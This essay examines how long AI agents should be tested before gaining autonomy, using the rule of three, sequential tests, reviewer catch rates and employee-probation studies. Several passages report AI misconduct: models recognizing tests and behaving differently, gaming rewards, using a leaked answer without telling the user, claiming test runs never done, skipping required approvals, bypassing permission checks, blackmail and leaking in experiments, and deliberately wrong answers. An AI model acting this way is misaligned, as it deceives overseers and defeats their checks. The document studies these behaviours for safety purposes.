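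Some faults also take a long time to appear. annawang suggests starting with a minimum of ten days and possibly raising it to 90, because more capable models begin to show problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as those involving large groups of agents, long tasks and memory. An agent could pass every test of two weeks or less and still go wrong in the third week of a job, perhaps because of a bad note it saved in the first.

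### Waiting in public

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's proposed wait but wants companies to learn more from it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that a company be barred from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a company that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build a successor. Public use would also help developers improve alignment and show governments what AI can do.

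AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of Patel's case convincing but doubts that a public period without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research. Millions of users would try far more things than a testing team could think of, but they would mostly ask for help with their own work. A model's behavior on those tasks may not predict what it does with access to its successor's training data.

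Public release also carries risks. Users might get the model to help with a cyberattack, or rivals might use it to speed up their own research. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards before release, and accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research.

Patel's rule addresses a problem with many existing delays, which restrict the public but not the developer. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the example of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026, and still hadn't released to the public four months later. Such a delay can reduce misuse by outsiders, but the company can meanwhile use the model to build a more capable one, and outsiders know less about what is happening. The piece tentatively recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. Anthropic's 14-day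 wait does restrict internal use, but only for one purpose and for a much shorter time.

### Counting miles

A waiting period can also be measured by use rather than time. California licenses driverless cars in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, before it can offer them to the public. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of driving in each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

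To get a permit to test without a driver, a company must cover the required distance and have $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds, a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the car. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission.

Counting miles ensures that the cars get some use, whereas a company could leave its cars in a garage for 60 days and learn nothing. However, a large fleet can finish very quickly. If each car drives 100 miles a day, ten cars need 50 days to complete 50,000 miles and 500 cars need one. The company with 500 cars would have hardly any time to investigate a near miss before applying for the next permit, and its cars would have met only one day's weather.

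The problem is worse for software, since a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once. With a thousand copies, it could complete 10,000 required hours of supervised work in ten hours. A minimum number of days would leave time to study the results, so a sensible rule would set minimums for both hours and days. How much a given number of hours or miles proves depends on how rare the feared failure is.

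### When the date arrives

A fixed minimum removes one source of pressure on gatekeepers. If the testers' reports cannot bring the date forward, a research team that wants the new model has no reason to rush them or to ask for a favourable verdict before day 14. The law Amodei proposes would also reduce the pressure from competitors, at least those in the same country, because they would have to wait too.

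The pressure returns when the minimum period ends. Research teams will have made plans for day 15, and anyone who wants to hold the model back longer will have to argue against those plans. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An extra month of testing would therefore also seem like a long delay, especially if the evidence of a problem was weak. Fourteen days probably seems short by comparison. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although investors may have been reacting to other parts of the essay.

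Under Patel's rule, the 90 days would start only at public release, so every week spent on safeguards against misuse would also delay the company's own research. Patel sees this as an advantage because it would discourage companies from keeping their best models to themselves. But it would also give them a reason to release a model before the safeguards were ready.

The hardest case for a fixed waiting period is a problem that appears near its end. Suppose testers discover on day 12 of a 14-day wait that a new model sometimes switches off its own activity log during long tasks, and they can't find out how often in the two days left. Under a purely fixed timetable, researchers could start using the model on day 15 anyway. If the company extends the wait until it understands the fault, the timetable becomes variable, and the testers again have to persuade someone.

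Under annawang's proposal, retraining a model would apparently restart the wait. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and the wait would run from the filing date. Changing the weights changes the hash, so a repaired model would need a new wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, but only to respond to a specific incident.

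Restarting the wait after a repair makes sense because the repair can introduce new faults, but it also means that the later a fault is found, the longer the total wait. A developer that finds a fault on day 12 could avoid another wait by changing the model's instructions or adding a monitor, since neither affects the weights. That would sometimes be an adequate repair, but it could also just hide the fault until the wait was over. To prevent this, a rule could require the auditor to approve any repair made in the last few days of the wait.

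Amodei's proposed law would at least let the government block the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, even after the waiting period had ended. With the voluntary 14-day wait, Anthropic would have to make that decision itself.

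## How much does a clean record prove?

Whether a stage ends on a set date or when a manager is satisfied, even a record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems if it is short. An agent that fails on average once in 500 actions has an 82% chance of completing its first 100 without a failure. A record can also look clean because the people reviewing the agent's work missed its failures, as they often do.

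### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with new operations. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some reported that none of their patients had died or even had complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication can be possible even if it hasn't happened yet. They recommended the rule of three, a formula from the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, when n is more than 30.

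The same formula works for agents. If an agent fails on a fraction p of its actions, and the actions are independent, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so p ≈ 3/n. An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's rate is below 3/n, because that also depends on how common bad agents are.

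Suppose a company requires 30 days without a failure before an invoice agent may pay bills unsupervised. An agent that takes 50 actions a day completes 1,500 in that time, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate per action at 0.2%. An agent that takes 5,000 a day completes 150,000, which puts the limit at 0.002%, 100 times lower.

The two records are equally informative about the next month, as long as each agent keeps working at the same pace. At the upper limit, either agent would fail about three times in its next 30 days. But a promotion often increases the pace, because the agent no longer has to wait for approvals. If the slower agent went from 50 actions a day to 5,000, it would fail about 300 times a month at its upper limit of 0.2%.

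The rule assumes that later work will resemble the work in the trial and that the agent will behave the same way after it. It also ignores everything people knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should include that knowledge, because "it is better to be candid than conservative", and that a cautious upper limit can distort later calculations. For instance, a manager might compare the agent's upper limit of 0.2% with a clerk's measured error rate of 0.1% and keep the clerk, although the agent's most likely error rate is lower than the clerk's. Including earlier knowledge is difficult with a new agent because much of it comes from the vendor.

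### Ten attempts at 300 clean actions

A company might promote an agent after 300 consecutive actions without a failure, rather than after a set number of days. By the rule of three, such a record puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's failure rate at about 1%. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 0.74 probability of passing this test (0.999³⁰⁰), and one that fails 1% of the time has a probability of only 0.05 (0.99³⁰⁰).

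The gate becomes much weaker if agents can try again. Over ten separate attempts, the worse agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.951¹⁰). If attempts are unlimited and any run of 300 clean actions counts, it is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,940 actions on average. That takes 39 days at 50 actions a day and less than half a day at 5,000.

A company that wants to allow ten attempts can make each one harder. Requiring 527 clean actions each time would reduce the worse agent's chance of passing to 0.5% per attempt and about 5% over all ten. The better agent would pass a single attempt 59% of the time but would almost certainly pass at least one of the ten.

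This works only if someone counts the attempts. If the vendor makes a small change after each failure and presents the result as a new agent, the count starts again at one. Sometimes that is fair, since the change may have repaired the fault. But if ten new versions all have the same fault, the chance that at least one passes the original gate is 40%, the same as for a single agent with ten attempts.

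### Keeping score as the results come in

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) develops a method for deciding after each result whether to stop or continue testing. Suppose the company would accept a failure rate of 0.1% but not 1%. The agent starts with a score of 1. After each action, the company multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 0.1% failure rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A clean action raises the score by about 0.9% (0.999/0.99). A failure is ten times as likely at the 1% rate, so it cuts the score to a tenth of its previous value. The company promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

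If an agent's true failure rate is 1%, its score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The expected score after the next action equals the current score, because 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. So the unacceptable agent has at most a 5% chance of promotion, however long it works and however often the manager checks the score.

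An agent with no failures reaches 20 after 332 actions, only slightly more than the simple gate required. Each failure adds about 254 clean actions to that requirement rather than restarting the count. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs about 445 actions on average. Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the company rejects the agent. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average to decide between the two failure rates.

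Many companies test agents much less than this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that AI practitioners are often advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases. A set that small can reveal faults, but an agent that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. The paper recommends tests based on e-values, newer statistics that work like the gambler's winnings. These tests control the risk of a false pass even if testers choose each case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like.

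*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a test of this kind for groups of AI agents. The test doesn't require successive tasks to be independent, and with the right settings it is identical to Wald's. In a simulation of 8,000 systems exactly at the borderline of 80% reliability, it wrongly certified at most 4.7%, within the 5% target. A team that watches an ordinary dashboard and stops when the numbers first look good has no such limit on how often it wrongly certifies a system.

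An agent can become unreliable after passing the test. In one demonstration, a system earned its certificate on task 14 and then failed 340 times in a row, and the certificate remained valid throughout. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider this correct, because the certificate records that the evidence crossed the threshold at some point. A company that uses such a test to promote agents therefore needs a separate rule for demoting them.

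### Failures too rare for a short trial

Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. If the cars have no failures, their formula is the one behind the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

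The cars would probably be involved in some deaths, which would make the required distances much longer. The table shows Kalra and Paddock's calculations for that fleet.

| Outcome | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | To measure the true rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
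| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

California proposed 50,000 miles for each testing stage. By the same formula, driving that far without a crash puts the upper limit at 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers. That distance is enough to expose a very bad car, but on its own it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

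By the end of June 2026, ten years after that calculation, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It still doesn't report a separate death rate, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The total also combines many software releases, so the current version has driven only part of that distance. Waymo acknowledges that dividing up the total would weaken the analysis.

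The record is long enough to draw conclusions about more common events. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Using only about 50 million driverless miles of data, an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes. In Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but the difference might be due to chance.

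An agent's worst failures may also be rare. Suppose the invoice agent could send the whole customer database to a stranger, and the company would tolerate a risk of one in a million per action. Showing that the risk is no higher would take three million clean actions. At 50 actions a day, that would take 164 years. At 5,000 a day, it would take 600 days, and the vendor would probably have replaced the agent by then. A 30-day trial would be long enough only if the agent took at least 100,000 actions a day.

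In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects to Kalra and Paddock that no one would develop a car without many precautions that give some confidence beforehand, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Simulation can also provide evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company could likewise replay known disasters to an agent thousands of times. This is probably the best evidence the company can get about severe failures, but it covers only the ones somebody thought to include.

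### Would anyone have noticed?

So far, the calculations have assumed that people notice every failure. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often they do when a coding agent asks for permission. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text was different.)

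The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode let through, so adding their refusals to the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts might also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

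Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since a very careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling because it suggests they are willing to say no when they are paying attention.

If reviewers catch only a fraction c of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record of n actions becomes 3/(cn). At a catch rate of 13.6%, the limit rises from 3/n to about 22/n. The table shows how missed failures affect the limit for the 1,500 actions from the 30-day stage, and the chance that an agent failing 1% of the time passes one attempt at 300 clean actions.

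| Share of failures noticed | Upper limit after 1,500 apparently clean actions | Chance that the 1% agent passes the 300-action gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 89% (automated check) | 0.22% | 7% |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 1.2% | 60% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.5% | 66% |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 4% | 86% |

If the error rate were at its upper limit of 1.5%, an agent with a spotless record would have made about 22 unnoticed mistakes in its 1,500 actions. The 300-action gate would also hardly distinguish good agents from bad ones. The agent that fails on 0.1% of actions would pass 96% of the time, and the one that fails on 1% would pass 66% of the time.

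The figure of 22/n shouldn't be treated as a constant, though. The testers' own files weren't at stake, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong digit in a bank account number is easy to miss. People other than reviewers also find mistakes. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the right one will eventually complain, so the company will find more failures if it waits before counting.

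The average may also not describe an individual manager. Every tester could have had a 13.6% chance of spotting a dangerous command, or 13.6% of them could spot nearly all such commands and the rest almost none. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it planted only one command per person. Depending on who reviews the company's invoices, a clean record might support the 3/n bound or be almost no evidence at all.

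### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A company can measure its reviewer's catch rate by periodically planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend alongside their promotion rule. If the company adds 20 false invoices to the 1,500 and the reviewer catches 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, and the upper limit on the agent's failure rate becomes 4/n, or 0.27%.

Twenty is a small sample, so a reviewer with a true catch rate of 54% would still have about a 5% chance of catching 15 or more. Using 54% to be safe gives a limit of about 0.37%, though the combined confidence is somewhat lower than 95% because both the catch rate and the failure rate are now uncertain. This is nearly twice the limit for a perfect reviewer (0.2%), but far below the 1.5% from the testers' average. The company has learned much more from the 20 false invoices than it would from another week of apparently clean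 work.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A false invoice for a million dollars from an unknown supplier would be too easy to catch and would inflate the reviewer's catch rate. The company should also spread the errors through the day, because the catch rate may be much lower after 50 approvals than at the start, and it must block any planted payment the reviewer approves. Reviewers who know about the checks will probably look harder. That is useful, but if the company later stops planting errors, the measured rate will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

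Seeded checks can test automated reviewers too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to test Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks that had succeeded. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

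### Copies that fail together

A company that can't rely on a tired manager might have a second agent check the first. But if both are copies of one model, they may have the same faults. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, with one agent handing its work to another. Ordinary code, rather than an AI model, scored the results.

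In 6,000 tasks where both agents ran the same small model, one failed on 39.4% and the other on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%. Some of this overlap could come from one agent passing bad work to the other, but the pattern also appeared in other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output.

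The second copy succeeded on only 8% of the tasks that the first had failed. When a model from another company took its place, that model succeeded on 13%. The agents' failures were less closely linked when they used different models, but the link was still strong. Whether the models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

These agents were doing their own share of the task. An agent told to look for mistakes might find more of them. The agents also failed far more often than a company would accept for real payments. When Bhardwaj and colleagues put a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, in the first position, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent, a smaller model from another company, failed on all 33. So few failures can't give a precise figure, but the result suggests that the link isn't limited to weak models.

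Shared faults can also make planted errors a less reliable test. An automated check that blocks 89% of the dangerous commands researchers write may block a smaller share of those the agent mistakes for safe, if the models behind the check and the agent were trained in similar ways. The agent's own past mistakes, including those found through complaints, would make a better test.

Copies can also make a record look longer than it is. If ten copies of a model all handle the same 150 invoices, the company has 1,500 results but not many more than 150 tests. The upper limit on the error rate is then close to 2%, instead of the 0.2% it would be if each copy had handled a different 150.

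Even a large number of different invoices may all come from the same circumstances. Suppose that about once a year, at an unpredictable time, a big supplier changes its invoice format in a way that makes every copy pay the wrong account. About 92% of 30-day trials would contain no such change, whether the copies handled 50 invoices a day or 5,000. By the rule of three, the company would have to run the trial for about three years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and adding more copies wouldn't shorten that time.

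## Does good behaviour during a trial period predict behaviour afterwards?

A clean record during a trial, however long, predicts later conduct only if the agent keeps behaving the same way afterwards. Two economists who counted sick days found that employees don't always do so.

Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, studied new employees at a large Italian bank as they finished probation. For the first 12 weeks, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, a court could make the bank take back anyone it had dismissed without good reason. Protection began after the same length of time for everyone, so the timetable was fixed.

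The study used weekly records for 858 people (545 men and 313 women) over their first 52 weeks. Sick leave took up 0.68% of working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards. The average employee missed less than half a day in the first 12 weeks and about three days in the next 40, compared with about 1.4 days had the earlier rate continued. The difference hardly changed when Ichino and Riphahn allowed for the season, the employees' personal characteristics and conditions at their branches. Diligent people leaving can't explain it either, since the same 858 people appear in every week.

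### Why absence rose

Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, found that absence jumped suddenly when protection began, particularly among men, and concluded that protection had caused the jump. New employees might also take more sick leave as they learn how much their colleagues take, or as they worry less about making a good impression, but either process would raise absence gradually.

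Reduced effort may not explain the whole jump in absences. Some employees may have come to work ill during probation, or put off minor operations until their jobs were safe. Ichino and Riphahn point out that people who work while ill can infect their colleagues, so some of the later absences may have benefited the bank.

Other studies found changes in the same direction but of different sizes. *Work Effort During and After Employment Probation* (Pfeifer, 2010) found that new white-collar staff at a German company were over 50% less likely to be absent during their three months' probation than in the following nine months. A working paper on school teachers, also called *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, found that a policy change cut their annual absences by roughly 10%.

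Bradley, Green and Leeves studied a variable timetable in *Employment Protection, Threat and Incentive Effects on Worker Effort*. In the public service of Queensland, Australia, departments could make temporary staff permanent at any time, so the researchers could separate the effect of a secure job from the effect of time served. Temporary staff took very little sick leave in their first two quarters and then much more, even though most did not change contract at that point. A permanent contract raised absence by only 15% to 23%, and in one check the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

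The Italian and Australian studies do not establish that people change less after a variable timetable than after a fixed one, because neither compared the two timetables within one organization. The employees had different jobs and employers and worked under different laws, and the researchers used different methods.

Probation can still be informative when conduct changes afterwards. The bank's employees were still at work 98.5% of the time after they gained protection. Those who were rarely absent on probation may also have remained the most reliable, but the published averages don't show whether they did.

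### A new model with the old one's record

An AI agent has no job protection to gain, but a vendor can replace its model overnight, so its trial record may come from a different model than the one later given more autonomy. The bank doesn't have this problem with a clerk, because it confirms the same person it has been watching.

A new model may be better than the one it replaces in some respects and worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares it with earlier models in about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5, an earlier model, to believe people who claimed authorization it couldn't verify, and slightly more willing to act without a required human approval. It was less likely to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. These differences were mostly small, but a company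 that switched from Opus 5 couldn't have predicted them from Opus 5's error rate.

One product name can also cover several models. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, and when those safeguards detect certain risky topics, an older model answers instead. Anthropic reports a test of whether instructions planted in an agent's working material could mislead it on coding tasks. Opus 4.8, an older model, handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the attempts Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. Ordinary work would trigger far fewer handovers than a test full of attacks, but a useful record would still show which model did each task.

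New instructions can change behaviour even if the model stays the same. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions the company used on its website than without them.

A company has to decide when to reset an agent's record. If it resets the record after every change, and the vendor updates the model every two months, an agent that needs three months at each level will never advance. But without any resets, the agent may eventually hold permissions that were granted because of how a very different system behaved.

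A reasonable compromise is to reset only the parts of the record that the change puts in doubt. If the invoice agent gets a new tool for converting currencies, the company could withdraw its authority over foreign payments but not domestic ones. Correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions probably needs no reset. A new model puts the whole record in doubt, but the company can recover much of the lost evidence quickly by giving the new version 500 old invoices, including those the previous version got wrong, and examining every decision on which the two versions differ. The company should first remove any notes the agent saved about those invoices, since they may contain the answers.

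If the new version does well, a short supervised period on live work may be enough to restore its level of autonomy. To catch gradual changes, the company should compare each version with the last one that completed a full trial, as annawang proposes for waiting periods.

### From drafting a payment to making one

A promotion usually changes the agent's work as well as its supervision. Suppose the invoice agent has drafted 1,500 payments without a mistake and is now allowed to send them. On its second day, the payment system stops responding halfway through a transfer. The agent can't tell whether the money has gone, so it sends the payment again and pays the supplier twice. The 1,500 drafts can't be used to predict how the agent handles this, because drafting never involved a transfer that might have failed.

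New permissions also make deliberate misconduct possible. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 invented workplace scenarios, with 25 responses to each. Misbehaviour was usually most common when a scenario contained both a threat and an opportunity, and close to zero in every model family when it contained neither. However, the AI model that judged the responses often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones. A drafting stage offers few opportunities to misbehave, so good and bad agents may produce the same clean record.

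The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models worked for a fictional company, with access to sensitive information and permission to send emails. Their assigned goals were harmless at first but later conflicted with the company's plans. In some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. The same models had scored well on ordinary safety tests. Because the experiment put the agents under unusual pressure, it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, but it does show that good results on such tests don't guarantee good behaviour in a different job.

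Longer tasks may create their own problems. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found cases where models skipped an approval step that their instructions required. The study's two AI judges disagreed most about this kind of behaviour, and one often marked it as a serious fault in transcripts that the other rated admirable.

A company could add stages between drafts and unlimited payments. The agent could first practise on a copy of the payment system that sometimes fails, then send only small payments that the bank can recall. Each stage would test at least some of the skills that the next one needs.

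### Can an agent tell that it is being tested?

An agent could also behave well in a trial because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which transcripts came from tests. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that a model rates every test transcript as more likely to be a test than any real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored highest in its family, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 at Google.

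These scores measure how well models can detect a test when asked, but models might not check for one without a prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the related point that asking a model about an interaction doesn't reveal whether it recognized a test while responding.

Researchers can also check whether models mention suspecting a test in the reasoning they write before they act. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed suspicion significantly more often than its earlier models. These counts are a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

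The problem has already affected safety assessments. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model showed such clear signs of recognizing the scenarios that the company didn't trust its behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment for a similar reason.

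*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that even models whose instructions described real use estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. This is slightly reassuring, because an agent that always suspects someone is checking has less reason to behave differently after its trial.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The best evidence that it matters comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed expressions of suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

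Other results suggest a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between settings. It also cites a study that found stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour. Anthropic saw "only modest behavioral effects" in Sonnet 5. These findings can all be true, because the effect may be small in most models but large in a few. A company therefore needs to know how large it is in the model it uses.

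A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a model may behave better if it recognizes a test of its alignment, but worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. Most of the models in the study considered, in more than half of their runs, whether internet services were simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found both patterns in an early version of Mythos 5.1. Sometimes the model appeared to recognize a test and behaved well without mentioning the test, and sometimes it appeared to regard the situation as fake and took an unauthorized action. The translations may be wrong, and Anthropic had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so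 they don't show how common either pattern is.

More realistic tests would help, but they wouldn't change every result in the same direction. When *Improving Evaluation Realism* made its scenarios more lifelike, some kinds of misbehaviour increased in two Claude models and decreased in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In a company's own trial, the invoices are real, so nothing in them looks artificial, but the agent may still be able to see whether a person has to approve each payment. To test whether this matters, the company could tell the agent that half of its payments, chosen at random, need approval and that the rest will go straight out, while someone in fact checks both halves before any money moves. If the error rates are similar, the approval step probably has little influence on the agent. The company could also remove the cue by making the agent submit every payment through the same request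 form at every level. Software would then pass the request to a person or approve it automatically, and the agent wouldn't see which.

### A date to wait for or a score to reach

Fixed and variable timetables give an agent different things to aim at. If an agent knows that supervision ends on September 1, it has a date to behave until. If it knows that a correction rate below 5% earns promotion, it has a score to reach. (Van Maanen and Schein expected variable timetables to make people conform, but they weren't thinking of a published pass mark.)

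An agent waiting for a date would have to know the date, want something that supervision prevents, and stick to its plan across many separate tasks. The evidence that agents do this is weak. Research on test awareness suggests that some models behave differently when they think someone is watching, which is one part of such a plan. But when Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, it found no long-term strategic deception. It did find the model getting round safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, seemingly to finish the user's task. Anthropic is cautious about its own methods because outside evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught some recent incidents.

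There is stronger evidence that models pursue scores in ways nobody intended. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details in some computer tasks, and the habit spread to other tasks. Anthropic has removed the faulty tasks from later training. In one test, someone had left the answer to a coding problem among the model's files, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. An early version also rewrote a browser game's computer opponent and reported that the new strategy "wins decisively" in test runs. It had no way of running the game, so a manager who counted reported tests would have credited it with testing it never did.

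*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited loopholes slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models. Models can also consider the consequences of a score. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that deliberately gave wrong answers after reasoning about the evaluation. Replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer in 2,402 of 2,419 cases. The prompts supplied the motive, so the study shows that models can aim for a particular score but doesn't show that they usually do.

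For now, gaming a threshold looks like the more realistic worry. It can happen without the agent knowing the threshold if the vendor uses the same measure to train the agent or to choose between versions. A company can make gaming harder by scoring the outcome it wants, such as the right supplier receiving the right amount, and by keeping some of its test cases secret.

A threshold can create an end date too. If nobody measures the correction rate after promotion, it stops counting once the agent reaches the threshold. Similarly, temporary staff in Queensland took less sick leave when their department was making more people permanent. Once they had permanent contracts themselves, how many people their department made permanent no longer affected their absence.

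### Checking after the promotion

The bank's employees changed when the bank lost its power to dismiss them. A company never has to give up that power over an agent, since it can make every permission revocable and keep checking a random sample of the work. If it does, both worries become less serious, because checks continue after the trial's end date and an agent promoted for a good score would be demoted for a bad one the next month.

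The share of work that the company checks determines how much harm the agent does before the company notices a change. If reviewers check a random 5% of payments and catch every error in that sample, the agent will make 20 wrong payments on average by the time they find one. If they check 20%, the average is five. These averages don't depend on how often the agent errs or how many payments it makes a day, though a faster agent will make its mistakes sooner.

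The sample has to be random, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell which payments are in it. The company should also check unusual payments more often than routine ones, because a random 5% might miss the only large transfer of the month.

Demotion works even if the agent doesn't know about it, because it takes away the permission. It also gives the vendor a reason to repair the agent, if the vendor loses money when its agent is demoted. But demotion can't recover a payment already sent to a criminal's account, so the most damaging actions may need approval however good the agent's record is.

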